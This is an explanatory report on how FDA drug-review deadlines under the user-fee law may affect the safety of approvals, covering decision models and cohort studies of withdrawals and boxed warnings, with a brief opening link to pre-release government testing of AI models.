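# Deadline pressure and the safety quality of regulatory approvals

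## Review clocks, goal dates and how drug safety is measured after approval

Many public agencies must decide on applications by a fixed date. The best-studied case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which since 1992 has committed to acting on most applications for new drugs within a set number of months. Researchers and FDA officials have argued since 2008 about whether a fixed date makes the decision worse. The question now also arises for artificial intelligence, because a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a window of up to 30 days in which the government may test certain powerful AI models before their wider release. There is no long record of such AI reviews to learn from, but for drugs there are hundreds of dated decisions and decades of records of their outcomes.

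### From submission to action letter

A firm that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA a new drug application, which contains the trial results and the drug's composition, manufacturing method and proposed label. The review clock, which is the time the FDA has to act, starts when the agency receives the application and runs out on the goal date. A review cycle lasts from submission until the FDA acts by sending either an approval letter or a complete response, which is a letter that lists what is missing.

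A firm that receives a complete response can fix and resubmit its application, which starts a new review clock. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures*, which covers 1998 to 2002, moves towards a two-month goal for resubmissions with only minor items, such as final labelling or a routine safety update, and allows six months for anything larger. If the firm submits a major amendment to its original application in the last three months before the goal date, the FDA gets three more months. Second review cycles used to be the norm. According to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, the FDA approved only a quarter of applications in the first cycle in the early 1990s, while more than half of its approval decisions in 1998 came in the first cycle.

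The FDA can meet a goal date with either a complete response or an approval. Woodcock and Junod, in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an FDA history of the programme, stress that the goals were "for an action, not for an approved application". A review team that still has doubts on the last day can therefore, at least formally, issue a complete response. Anyone who claims that deadlines push the FDA into bad approvals has to explain why the team would approve the drug instead.

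### The goals of the user-fee law

Before 1992, review clocks had little effect on how long approval took. Woodcock and Junod describe firms that submitted unfinished applications, with blank pages for studies still under way, and files that sat idle while one group of reviewers waited for another. Janet Woodcock directed drug evaluation at the FDA, so this is the agency's own view of its past. A disorderly application could take six or seven years. By the FDA's figures, the median time to approval was 29 months in 1987 and still 21 months in 1991.

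The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA, here the user-fee law) was a bargain in which drug firms would pay fees and the FDA would hire reviewers and accept timetables. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* explains that the industry's trade association insisted that the money come on top of the agency's ordinary budget and go only to drug review, and that the law contains both conditions. Woodcock and Junod report that an approval even one month earlier saved a firm more than the fee.

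The best-known goals are for the FDA to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. The FDA classes an application as priority if the drug promises a significant improvement on existing treatment. The 1997 renewal cut the standard goal to 10 months. Both changes were phased in. The table combines the goals in FDA's *PDUFA Performance Goals, FY 1993* with those in the later document, by the fiscal year in which the application arrived.

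| Fiscal year | Standard applications | Priority applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 55% within 12 months | no separate goal |
| 1995 | 70% within 12 months | no separate goal |
| 1996 | 80% within 12 months | no separate goal |
| 1997–1998 | 90% within 12 months | 90% within 6 months |
| 1999 | 90% within 12 months, 30% within 10 | 90% within 6 months |
| 2000 | 90% within 12 months, 50% within 10 | 90% within 6 months |
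| 2001 | 90% within 12 months, 70% within 10 | 90% within 6 months |
| 2002 | 90% within 10 months | 90% within 6 months |

This gradual change makes some approvals hard for researchers to classify. A standard application that arrived in fiscal 1998 had only a 12-month goal, although popular accounts, such as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, give ten months as the standard deadline from 1997. A standard application that arrived between 1999 and 2001 effectively had both a ten-month and a 12-month goal. If the FDA approved such a drug in month 12, it met the 12-month goal but was two months late under the ten-month one. Most studies define a near-deadline approval as one given in the last two months before the goal date, so they have to decide whether to count that approval as near-deadline.

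The review goals are commitments that no law obliges the FDA to meet, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008, but Congress has tied the periodic renewal of user fees to the agency's performance. That year, the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews. The financial pressure applies to the agency's overall record, since a 90% target lets it miss one date in ten and still meet its commitment. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard professor of government whose studies opened the present dispute, told Harvard Magazine that missing a single date mainly hurts the agency's reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as the date approaches.

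### The 180-day limit that did not bind

The FDA already had a stricter deadline. In 1962 Congress gave it 180 days from the filing of an application to either approve the drug or offer the firm a hearing, unless the FDA and the firm agreed on a longer period. *FDA Drug Review Timeline Transparency; Statement of Policy*, from the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), points out that Congress never repealed this deadline. In 1963 the acting head of the FDA's new-drug division pledged to finish well inside the limit for applications with good evidence, but the median review times of the 1980s show that the FDA did not keep this pledge.

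The courts also did little to enforce the 180-day limit. In 1991 Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, asked a federal appeals court to make the FDA speed up its reviews. The court agreed that the agency was violating the limit but declined to order anything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Plea on Generic Drugs*. Citeline's *BARRs ATTEMPT TO FORCE FASTER ANDA REVIEWS DENIED BY APPELLATE COURT* quotes the judges as saying that the agency's freedom to divide its budget among its projects was "not for us to hijack". A firm did win in 2006, after the FDA left an application for the growth hormone Omnitrope undecided and argued that the 180 days were "aspirational". Urbina (2006), in *Sandoz, Inc. v. Leavitt*, held that they were mandatory and granted relief. By then the wait was approaching 1,000 days, and the judge required the FDA only to take one of the steps in the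 statute, which did not have to be approval.

HHS later checked 48 drugs that the FDA had approved in 2019 and found that 38 had taken more than 180 days from submission, though it said the delay may have been justified in many cases. The dates in its table show that the FDA was working to its goal dates instead. Six approvals came exactly eight months after submission and four came exactly twelve months after. Those were the goal dates for priority and standard new drugs by then, following a 2012 change to the clock. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet (2021) commented that the FDA had never met the 180-day limit consistently and that the negotiated timelines had long since replaced it.

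The FDA has mostly met the review goals tied to user fees, which no statute required it to meet, whereas it disregarded its statutory deadline for decades. The FDA reported that it met or exceeded every goal of the first user-fee law and nearly every goal of the second. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency met its goals for 637 applications from fiscal years 2014 to 2018. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reflects this difference by defining a deadline as a target time together with a penalty for missing it. The paper also states that the FDA faced no time constraints on drug reviews in the two decades before 1992, which is close to accurate in practice but legally wrong, because the statutory deadline was in force.

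The 1992 law introduced goal dates and additional staff at the same time, so the penalty alone may not explain the faster approvals. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) attributes them to the reviewers whom the fees paid for. In any before-and-after comparison of the law's effect on safety, it will also be hard to separate the effect of the dates from that of the added staff.

### What counts as a safety problem

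A study of deadlines needs some sign that an approval was a mistake, or at least that the FDA knew too little when it approved the drug. Most studies use postmarket safety events, which are regulatory signs of safety problems after approval.

The most serious measure of a drug's safety after approval is a safety-based withdrawal, where the drug leaves the market because of the harm it does. Withdrawals are rare, and counting them leaves out every danger that the FDA and the firm handle by changing the label. The next most serious measure is a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning the FDA can put on a label (older papers call it a black-box warning). Studies count only boxes added after approval, so they rightly leave out dangers that reviewers spotted in time and boxed from the start. But they also leave out dangers that nobody has found yet, and finding one depends on how many people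 take the drug and how hard anyone looks. KFF Health News reports that of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, only 21 had been withdrawn or given a boxed warning when Carpenter's first study came out. With numbers that small, moving a few drugs from one group to another can change a result.

Safety alerts are more common. Carpenter and colleagues count letters, press releases and health advisories that the FDA and firms issued between 1996 and 2008. A raw count gives minor and serious notices the same weight, and a much-discussed drug may receive several alerts for one problem.

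The weakest of the four regulatory measures is dosage-form discontinuation, where a firm stops selling one form of a drug, say the injection, and keeps the tablet. Carpenter and colleagues call this measure only indirectly related to safety and concede that in many cases the cause is weak demand. Discontinuing a form can also be the first step in a drug's "quiet exit", and Harvard Magazine says it often is.

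Adverse-event reports reflect harm to patients more directly. Physicians and manufacturers report suspected drug harms to the FDA's MedWatch system. Carpenter and colleagues warn that underreporting is massive and that one can never be certain the drug caused the harm in a given case. The reports also don't count how many people took the drug. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that each safety-based withdrawal is associated with 29,741 additional reports linked to a death, but they treat this figure as only suggestive. Their caution is right, because only a widely used drug would gather so many reports, and the figure may reflect sales as much as danger.

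Time since approval distorts all of these measures, because a drug approved in 1994 has had ten more years for safety problems to emerge than one approved in 2004. The measures also leave out the opposite error, approving a good drug late or not at all, so a regulator that approved nothing would have a perfect score on each of them.

### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

Most of the safety results in this literature are odds ratios. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 near-deadline approvals later receive a boxed warning, compared with 4 of 100 other approvals. The odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111, in the first group and 4 to 96, or 0.042, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

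An odds ratio of 2.7 here means that the warning is 2.5 times as likely, since the probabilities are 10% and 4%. The two measures are close when events are rare, so confusing them does little harm. If the probabilities were 50% and 20%, the warning would still be 2.5 times as likely, but the odds ratio would be 4. Carpenter and colleagues describe odds ratios as multiples of probability in places, and press reports do so more freely.

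The counts in the invented example are so small that the difference between ten warnings and four could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.8 to 8.8, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Published ratios usually come from regressions that also adjust for other differences between the drugs, such as year of submission and priority status, but regressions can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded.

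A hazard ratio compares rates over time. Suppose 40 applications are still waiting at the start of month 9 and the FDA approves 2 of them that month. The hazard of approval is 2 in 40, or 5%. In month 10 it approves 19 of the remaining 38, a hazard of 50%, so the hazard ratio between the two months is 10. If the hazard then drops back in month 11, approvals are bunched just before the deadline. Researchers can apply the same method to the time from approval to a withdrawal or a warning, which accounts for older drugs having been on the market longer. A high hazard of approval in the last month does not by itself show whether those approvals were worse.

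### Speed, deadline proximity and window length

Public debate about drug deadlines tends to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether faster reviews produce less safe drugs, whether decisions made close to a deadline are less safe, and whether a shorter review window makes decisions less safe.

If a standard drug has a ten-month review clock, an FDA approval in month 5 is fast and comes well before the deadline. An approval in month 10 is near the deadline but took twice as long, and one in month 14 is slower still and well past the deadline. Within a single clock, near-deadline approvals are therefore slower than early ones, so a higher rate of safety problems among them cannot be explained simply by haste over the whole review. The usual comparison group, "all other approvals", mixes the fastest reviews with the slowest.

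Speed has two common measures. Review time is the time the FDA spends on the application. Approval time, as the FDA's *FY 1999 Performance Report* defines it, runs from submission to the approval letter and includes the time the firm takes to answer the deficiencies the FDA has noted. A drug with an approval time of 20 months may have had two short reviews separated by a long wait for the firm. It may also have been approved a week before the goal date of its second review cycle, long after the goal date of its first. A study that counts only from the first submission would not show that the approval came just before a goal date.

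Window length is the total time a review clock allows. It varies only when someone changes the clock's length or assigns a drug to a different clock. Estimating its effect therefore requires comparing drugs from different years, or priority drugs with standard ones, and these groups differ in many other ways. If the harm comes from a rush at the end, extending the window from 10 months to 12 might only delay the rush. If the harm comes from too little time overall, the two extra months would help drugs approved early in the window as well as those approved late.

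## Theory: why a deadline can lower the standard of decisions made near it

A careful regulator may still approve worse products just before a deadline because it weighs the penalty for being late against the chance of a mistake. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models drug approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which a regulator keeps learning about a product and has to choose when to approve it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another month of study is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. A penalty for lateness makes waiting less worthwhile in the last month before the deadline, when another month of study would make the decision late.

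### A worked example

Suppose a regulator counts approving a dangerous product as 100 units of harm and each month of delay as 2. Another month of study catches half of all dangerous products. If a product has a chance q of being dangerous, the extra month prevents an expected harm of 0.5 × q × 100, or 50q. This is more than 2 whenever q is above 4%, so the regulator studies products above that threshold and approves those below it.

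The chance that a product is dangerous falls with every month of study that finds nothing wrong. If 100 products each start with a 16% chance of being dangerous, about 16 of them are. The first month of study catches 8, which leaves 8 dangerous products among the remaining 92 (8.7%). The second month leaves 4 among 88 (4.5%), and the third leaves 2 among 86 (2.3%). The regulator then approves all 86.

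Now suppose there is a deadline at the end of the first month, and missing it costs the regulator 4 more. Another month of study now costs 6, so it is worthwhile only if 50q is more than 6, and the threshold rises from 4% to 12%. The regulator approves products between 4% and 12% that it would otherwise have studied. All 92 remaining products are in that range, so it approves them all, including 8 dangerous ones instead of 2. The six extra dangerous products cost 600, while two more months of study would have cost 360. If only the regulator bears the penalty, the deadline has left the public worse off by 240.

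The 12% threshold applies to a regulator that considers only one more month at a time. If the regulator also considered the benefit of later months, the threshold would be about 10.5%, and the regulator would still approve the 92 products.

Once the deadline has passed, the regulator has already incurred the penalty, so the threshold drops back to 4%. Any product still under review had a chance of danger above 12% on the day of the deadline. One clean month still leaves that chance at about 6% or more, so the regulator approves nothing in the first month after the deadline. A product that was just over 12% needs two clean months, which lower its chance of danger to about 3%. Approvals therefore cluster before the deadline, and the late ones are safer than those made just before it.

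### The general model

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, work out the same idea for a regulator that learns continuously. Evidence of a product's quality builds up gradually and with random noise, while adverse events come suddenly and always lower the regulator's estimate. The regulator starts with a rough expectation of quality, whose variance (a measure of uncertainty) is s. If the noise in one month's evidence has variance σ², the uncertainty that remains after t months is

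V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

For instance, if s is 4 and σ² is 12, the first month cuts the uncertainty from 4 to 3, but the eleventh cuts it only from 0.92 to 0.86. Because the regulator learns less each month, it gradually lowers its barrier, the lowest estimate at which it will approve a product. It approves the product the first time the estimate crosses the barrier.

Carpenter and Grimmer then add a bonus for approving by a certain date, which works like a penalty for lateness. The bonus lowers the barrier, which jumps back up when the date passes. They prove that approvals come sooner, that none come immediately after the date, and that a larger bonus may raise the chance of approving a bad product but cannot lower it. *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows that the hazard of approval peaks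 right before the date, and the FDA's approvals do bunch just before its deadlines.

The harm from the bonus depends heavily on its size. In the 2009 simulations, small increases made almost no difference to the rate of wrongful approvals when the bonus was low or very high, but changed the rate considerably when it was between 11 and 13 (in the model's arbitrary units). A legislature that tried a mild penalty and saw no harm would therefore learn little about whether a stiffer one would cause harm.

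The theory does not establish whether longer windows are safer in general. Carpenter and Grimmer prove that offering the same bonus for longer can increase wrongful approvals, because more doubtful products have time to cross the lowered barrier. In the worked example, a longer window helps: with a deadline after three months instead of one, the regulator would approve the 86 products at 2.3%, exactly as it would with no deadline. In Carpenter and Grimmer's equations, the barrier is lowered by the same amount throughout the window, however far off the deadline is. In the example, the penalty matters only in the last month, because studying for another month before then doesn't make the review late. The example's assumption seems more realistic for a ten-month drug review, where a team in month 3 can carry on to month 4 without missing the deadline.

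### Why pressure might favour approval

In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, the regulator earns the bonus only by approving a product. The FDA can also meet its goal date by refusing approval in a complete response letter. If refusing had no downside, the regulator in the worked example could send this letter for every product between 4% and 12%, keep studying and always avoid the penalty. The theory therefore works only if refusals have a separate downside for the regulator.

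Part of that cost is delay. If a complete response leads to a two-month second review that also catches half of dangerous products, the delay costs 4, ignoring the time the firm needs to reply. That is less than the 6 for a late decision, so the threshold rises only to 8%. A six-month second review costs 12, so the regulator would rather miss the deadline. A quick route for resubmissions therefore limits the damage a deadline can do but doesn't remove it.

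Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, include refusals in their model. The regulator gains R for each approval, loses C if the drug turns out to be unsafe, and gets nothing for a refusal. It can also pay d to wait one period and learn for certain whether the drug is safe. If p is the chance that the drug is safe, the best rule is:

- approve now if p > 1 − d/(C − R)
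- refuse now if p < d/R
- wait if p is in between

With R = 10, C = 110 and d = 2, the regulator approves at once if the chance of danger is below 2% and refuses at once if it is above 80%. If d rises to 6, it approves below 6% and refuses above 40%. Pressure therefore produces more hasty refusals as well as more hasty approvals. The model predicts that a higher d leads to more approvals and lowers their average quality, but it doesn't explain why a regulator under pressure would avoid refusals.

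Cohen and colleagues consider how people judge regulators. Agencies and the press count approvals, and the FDA cites its number of approvals when it asks Congress for money. A refusal meets immediate resistance from the firm and perhaps from patients, while nobody sees the harm it prevented. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may lean towards approval by default, since about 60% of applications succeed.

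Carpenter and colleagues make a similar argument about lateness. Everyone can see immediately when an agency misses a deadline, and Congress can respond by cutting its resources. The damage to its reputation from poor decisions is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to develop, if it comes at all. This argument explains why a team would avoid missing a deadline better than why it would avoid issuing a complete response, which also meets the deadline. Only the pressures that Cohen and colleagues describe apply differently to approvals and complete responses.

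Carpenter and Grimmer assume that a drug regulator's main aim may be to protect its reputation. That gives it a strong reason to fear approving a drug that later turns out to be dangerous, which counters the pressure of a deadline. But a deadline could lower the standard of decisions even if it outweighed that fear only for drugs near the approval threshold.

Rushing could do harm even when the choice between approval and refusal is easy, because the FDA also decides which doses, uses and warnings to approve. Cohen and colleagues point out that a hurried reviewer may accept an unsafe dose or fail to highlight a dangerous interaction. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the last stages of a review because that is when the agency settles the label and its plans for managing risks. A team that is sure the drug should be sold may accept a weaker warning rather than send a complete response over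 one line of the label. This seems the most plausible way for a deadline to cause harm, since it doesn't require anyone to approve a drug they believe should be refused.

### The case for deadlines

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, treat control over timing as one of the basic ways Congress, the President and the courts can direct an agency. Without that control, an agency can defeat a policy by never acting on it. Deadlines don't always prevent this, and Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 statutory deadlines that federal agencies have missed. But deadlines do tend to speed agencies up. Even Carpenter and Grimmer, who do not advocate deadlines, cite Gersen and O'Connell's work as evidence that agencies write rules faster under them.

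Delay also does harm: Wu (2025) quotes a 1980 appeals court ruling that it can deprive firms, their competitors and the public of "rights and economic opportunities". For drugs, the public includes patients waiting for a treatment that works. A regulator may not feel their loss as strongly as they do, which Carpenter and Grimmer give as one possible reason for imposing a deadline. Suppose that in the worked example a month's delay harms society by 6, but the regulator counts only 2. The penalty of 4 then makes up the difference and moves the regulator exactly to the right threshold, 12%.

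However, the correction comes only in the last month of the review. Before then, the regulator still uses its 4% threshold and studies too much. Cohen and colleagues make the same objection to rushed approvals at the end of the year. If an agency is too cautious in general, they argue, it should relax its standard for all drugs, not just for those that come up at a busy time.

Some delay is procrastination rather than caution. Cohen and colleagues cite work in behavioural economics that proposes deadlines as a remedy and shows how they can help distinguish useful delay from procrastination. If an application would otherwise sit unread for months, a deadline can bring the decision forward without reducing the time spent studying it. The stopping models omit this benefit because they assume the regulator learns something in every period it waits.

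Carpenter and Grimmer show that a deadline can make approval times more variable overall, which weakens the argument that a known goal date helps firms plan launches. The deadline leads the regulator to approve one group of products by the date and another well afterwards, and the gap between the groups can outweigh the greater regularity within each. This gives firms in the first group more certainty but may leave the rest with less.

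Carpenter and Grimmer do not claim that deadlines are harmful on balance. A deadline brings forward good products that the regulator would have approved later anyway, and this gain may outweigh the harm from additional mistakes. A higher rate of safety problems among products approved just before the goal date would therefore be evidence of some harm, but would not show that the deadline does more harm than good.

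### Rushing or sorting

Such a higher rate might come from differences between applications rather than from rushing. A review team learns early which applications are troublesome. It can approve the easy ones quickly, spend the whole window on harder ones, and send the worst back with a complete response, so that their approval comes long after the first goal date. The date of approval would then reflect the quality of the application, and the deadline need not have lowered anyone's standard. Cohen and colleagues consider a version of this explanation for the end of the year, when agencies might be clearing complex cases they had saved up.

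What sorting predicts for late approvals depends on whether the extra time solves the problems that caused the delay.

| Time of approval | Rushing | Sorting, problems remain | Sorting, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well before the goal date | Usual standard, few safety problems | Easy applications, fewest problems | Easy applications, few problems |
| Just before | Lower standard, most problems | Harder applications, more problems | Harder applications, possibly most problems |
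| After | A lull, then the usual standard and fewer problems | Worst applications, most problems | Worst applications but further study, fewer problems |

Comparing early and near-deadline approvals can't separate the explanations, since each predicts more problems just before the deadline. Approvals after the deadline are more informative. If they have the most safety problems, that counts against rushing as the main cause. If they have fewer than the near-deadline group, that rules out the simplest form of sorting, but the FDA may have used the extra months to fix bad applications.

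Carpenter and Grimmer suggest comparing approvals immediately before the deadline with those immediately after it. This would work like an experiment if chance decided which side of the date a drug fell on. But their own model predicts no approvals immediately after the date, and reviewers probably had doubts about the drugs that do miss it. The comparison is therefore least like an experiment close to the deadline, where the method requires the drugs on each side to be similar.

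Changes in the goal date offer another test. If drugs approved in month 10 have more safety problems only because difficult reviews take about that long, the same excess should appear before 1992, when the FDA had no goal dates. If the date itself matters, the excess should appear only after the user-fee law and should move with the date, which for standard drugs went from 12 months to 10. Even that pattern would not prove that deadline pressure is the cause, because a new date also changes when the FDA sends applications back, and therefore which drugs are left to approve in the final weeks.

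## Cohort studies comparing drugs approved near the goal date with others

The most direct way to look for harm from deadlines is to group all the new drugs from a given period by when in the review they were approved, then count the later safety problems in each group. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) did this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, the study that opened the dispute. They examined 313 new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient the FDA had never approved before) from 1993 to 2004.

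The study found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the last two months before its deadline as at other times, and 97 of the 313 approvals came in those two months. Seven of the 97 drugs later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 4 of the other 216. The odds ratios were 5.5 for withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), 4.4 for new boxed warnings (1.2 to 20.5), and 3.3 for discontinued dosage forms (1.5 to 7.5). The authors later revised these figures after FDA economists challenged the study.

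The withdrawal rates are 7.2% and 1.9%, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 4.1. If the near-deadline drugs had been withdrawn at the same rate as the rest, about two of them would have left the market, so the excess is roughly five drugs in twelve years. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a single withdrawn drug from the near-deadline group to the other group lowers the unadjusted ratio to 2.8, with an interval from 0.8 to 9.5, which includes 1.

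The comparison group of 216 drugs mixes early approvals with late ones. In *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) separated the two. They reported that near-deadline drugs had a substantially different record after approval from both drugs approved after the deadline and drugs approved very early. The comparison with later approvals is more useful for distinguishing the effects of rushed review from differences in the kinds of drugs approved at each time.

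Review length did not predict safety problems in the 2008 study. This is weak evidence that fast reviews are harmless, because a sample with 11 withdrawals could easily miss a real effect of speed. The result does suggest that short reviews do not explain the difference between the near-deadline drugs and the others.

### When approvals came, before and after the law

Carpenter and colleagues' later study, from 2012, has much better evidence on timing. It covers 1,034 new molecular entities that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, so it includes four decades of reviews without user-fee goal dates. They estimated the hazard of approval in each month of review with a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. They adjusted for the year of submission, the number of staff at the FDA's drug centre and the identity of the 50 largest firms, and analysed priority and standard drugs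 separately.

A Cox model cancels out whatever all drugs have in common at the same point in their reviews, so each ratio in the table compares drugs in a given month under one set of rules with drugs equally far into review under other rules. The columns show months from the deadline.

| Drugs and goal | 2 before | 1 before | Deadline month | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after | 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
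| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 1.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Standard, 12 months | 0.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Standard, 10 months | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 1.8 |

For a priority drug still under review in month 6, the hazard of approval was 17.5 times as high as before the law. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with a ratio of 0.057 for month 6 in the earlier period, but that figure is 1 divided by 17.5, so it adds no separate evidence.

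The results for standard drugs are more persuasive because the peak in approvals moved when the goal did. Drugs submitted between 1993 and 1997 had a 12-month goal, and their approvals peaked in month 12. After the goal changed to ten months, approvals peaked in month 10. The fall in month 12 (p = 0.02) and the rise in month 10 (p = 0.004) were both statistically significant. The user fees also paid for more reviewers, but it is hard to see why that would produce a peak in one particular month and then move it to another, so the effect of the goal dates on timing, at least, can be separated from the effect of the extra money.

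The lull that the stopping models predict after the deadline is less clear. For priority drugs, the ratio was still 11.1 in month 7 and fell only in month 8. For standard drugs with a ten-month goal, the hazard in month 10 was about twice that in month 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the drugs approved just after the date probably missed it by days and had the same hurried final weeks as drugs approved on time, which would make them a poor example of approvals without deadline pressure.

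In all three rows the ratio rises again three months after the deadline. Many of these approvals probably came just before a goal date that a major amendment had extended by three months. If so, approvals bunch before deadlines more than the main peaks show, and some approvals that look late were also made just before a deadline.

An important limit of the timing analysis is that it includes only drugs the FDA eventually approved. Carpenter and colleagues explain that data on the others are not consistently available. They add that the agency faces different incentives when it rejects a drug, since a rejection before the deadline returns the work to the firm and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation. Complete responses probably bunch before the deadline too. The peaks show that the dates govern when the FDA acts, but not that they make it more likely to approve a drug.

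### Safety problems in the larger sample

Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 new molecular entities approved between 1993 and 2007. They counted an approval as near-deadline if it came in the deadline month or the month before. Their regressions adjusted for priority status, year of submission, the firm's number of earlier approvals and the number of drugs already on the market for the same disease. They also included a separate term for each of the 137 diseases the drugs treat. Because the disease largely determines which FDA division reviews a drug, these terms also adjust for lasting differences between divisions. That adjustment is imprecise because there are fewer than three drugs per disease on average.

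The table sets the odds ratios beside those of the 2008 study. The intervals for the 2012 study follow from its published standard errors.

| Outcome | 2008 study, as first published | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-based withdrawal | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.92 (1.5 to 32) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.27 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.54 (0.8 to 2.9) |

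Among the 247 drugs that the FDA approved after 1995, those approved near the deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts than the others (interval 13% to 157%). The deadline effect was similar for priority and standard drugs on every measure except dosage forms, where it appeared only among standard drugs.

The two columns agree on withdrawals and boxed warnings, but they are far from independent. Both samples start in 1993, and the second extends the first by only three years, so most of the drugs are likely to be the same. The second study is closer to a reanalysis with a few more drugs and a different model than to a replication.

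The dosage-form result changed the most. It had the narrowest interval of the three in 2008 but was no longer statistically significant in 2012. Losing it weakens the case against deadlines only slightly, because discontinuing a dosage form is the weakest measure of safety. But it had looked more secure than the other two results and more or less disappeared after modest changes to the sample and model, which is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the others.

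Carpenter and colleagues also used matching, which tries to make two groups alike before comparing them. Optimal matching pairs near-deadline drugs with other drugs so that the total difference in recorded traits is as small as possible. Coarsened exact matching sorts drugs into bins by their traits and discards any drug whose bin contains none from the opposite group. Discarding these drugs usually gives closer matches but leaves fewer drugs to compare. The team reports that results varied slightly across specifications. Many of the links between near-deadline approval and safety problems remained significant, and none of the checks produced a significant link in the opposite direction.

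In one of these checks, Carpenter and colleagues matched near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at a comparable point in the review before 1992. They report that the comparison supported their main finding. This comparison is a good test of the sorting explanation in principle, but the FDA got better at detecting harm over the same period, so newer drugs may have had more recorded problems even if they were no riskier. Carpenter and colleagues think the deadline effect is too large for better detection to explain. That argument is stronger for their comparisons among drugs submitted after 1992, which adjust for the year of submission, than for a comparison across the two periods.

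### Drugs with more than one review cycle

The 2012 study counts the months for every drug from its first submission. This is straightforward for drugs that the FDA approves in the first review cycle, but the agency approves many drugs in later cycles.

If the FDA approves a drug on the last day of its second review cycle or at the end of a three-month extension, the review team faced a deadline as real as the first one, but the study doesn't count the drug as approved near a deadline.

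This choice could bias the results in either direction. If deadline pressure makes drugs less safe, the comparison group includes some of the affected drugs, and the estimate is smaller than the true effect. But drugs approved in a second cycle have had months of extra study, and the firm has had to answer the FDA's objections. If that makes them safer, they lower the rate of problems in the comparison group, and the odds ratio partly measures the benefit of a second review rather than the effect of approval near the goal date.

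No other way of coding these drugs is clearly better. Researchers could measure how close each approval came to the goal date of its final review cycle. But the FDA meets most of its goals, often on the last day, so a large share of drugs would count as near-deadline approvals and the comparison group would be small and unusual. Researchers could instead leave out every drug that needed more than one cycle, but they would then mostly be comparing near-deadline approvals with quicker ones, which are likely to be the easiest applications.

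The phasing-in of the ten-month goal causes a similar difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues treat ten months as the deadline for standard drugs from 1997, so a drug submitted in 1999 and approved in month 12 counts as late. This is partly justified because the agency was ahead of schedule. The 2007 companion paper reports that 51% of applications for fiscal 1999 were meeting the ten-month goal, when the target was only 30%.

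### A second team and a later cohort

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied a later group of drugs to find which characteristics known on the day of approval were associated with later safety problems. Near-deadline approval was one of the seven they examined. The others included the type of drug, the disease area, priority review and the length of the review.

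They studied every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, a total of 183 pharmaceuticals and 39 biologics (drugs made from living organisms or their products), according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. They followed the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted 123 safety events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. These events affected 32% of the drugs. According to the medical news site Healio (2017), 23.6% of the drugs were near-deadline approvals, compared with 31% in the 2008 study.

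Downing and colleagues used incidence rate ratios, which compare events per year of follow-up and so allow for the drugs' different ages. Near-deadline approvals had 1.90 times the event rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate is smaller than those of Carpenter's teams and much more precise, because it rests on many more events. But those events were mainly warnings and communications. Only three were withdrawals, which is too few to draw conclusions about withdrawals, the outcome for which the earlier studies found their largest ratios.

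This study comes closest to independent confirmation because a different team found the link with a different method. However, it shares some of its drugs with the earlier samples, which include approvals from 2001 onwards. It also tested many characteristics at once, and in such studies some results will appear significant by chance. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics* (2017) reports that the researchers advise caution in interpreting their findings.

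Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events per year as drugs with longer reviews (ratio 0.46, interval 0.24 to 0.87). If speed were dangerous in itself, these drugs should have done worse. But the FDA may have reviewed them quickly because their applications were strong, so the result does not show that fast reviews make drugs safer.

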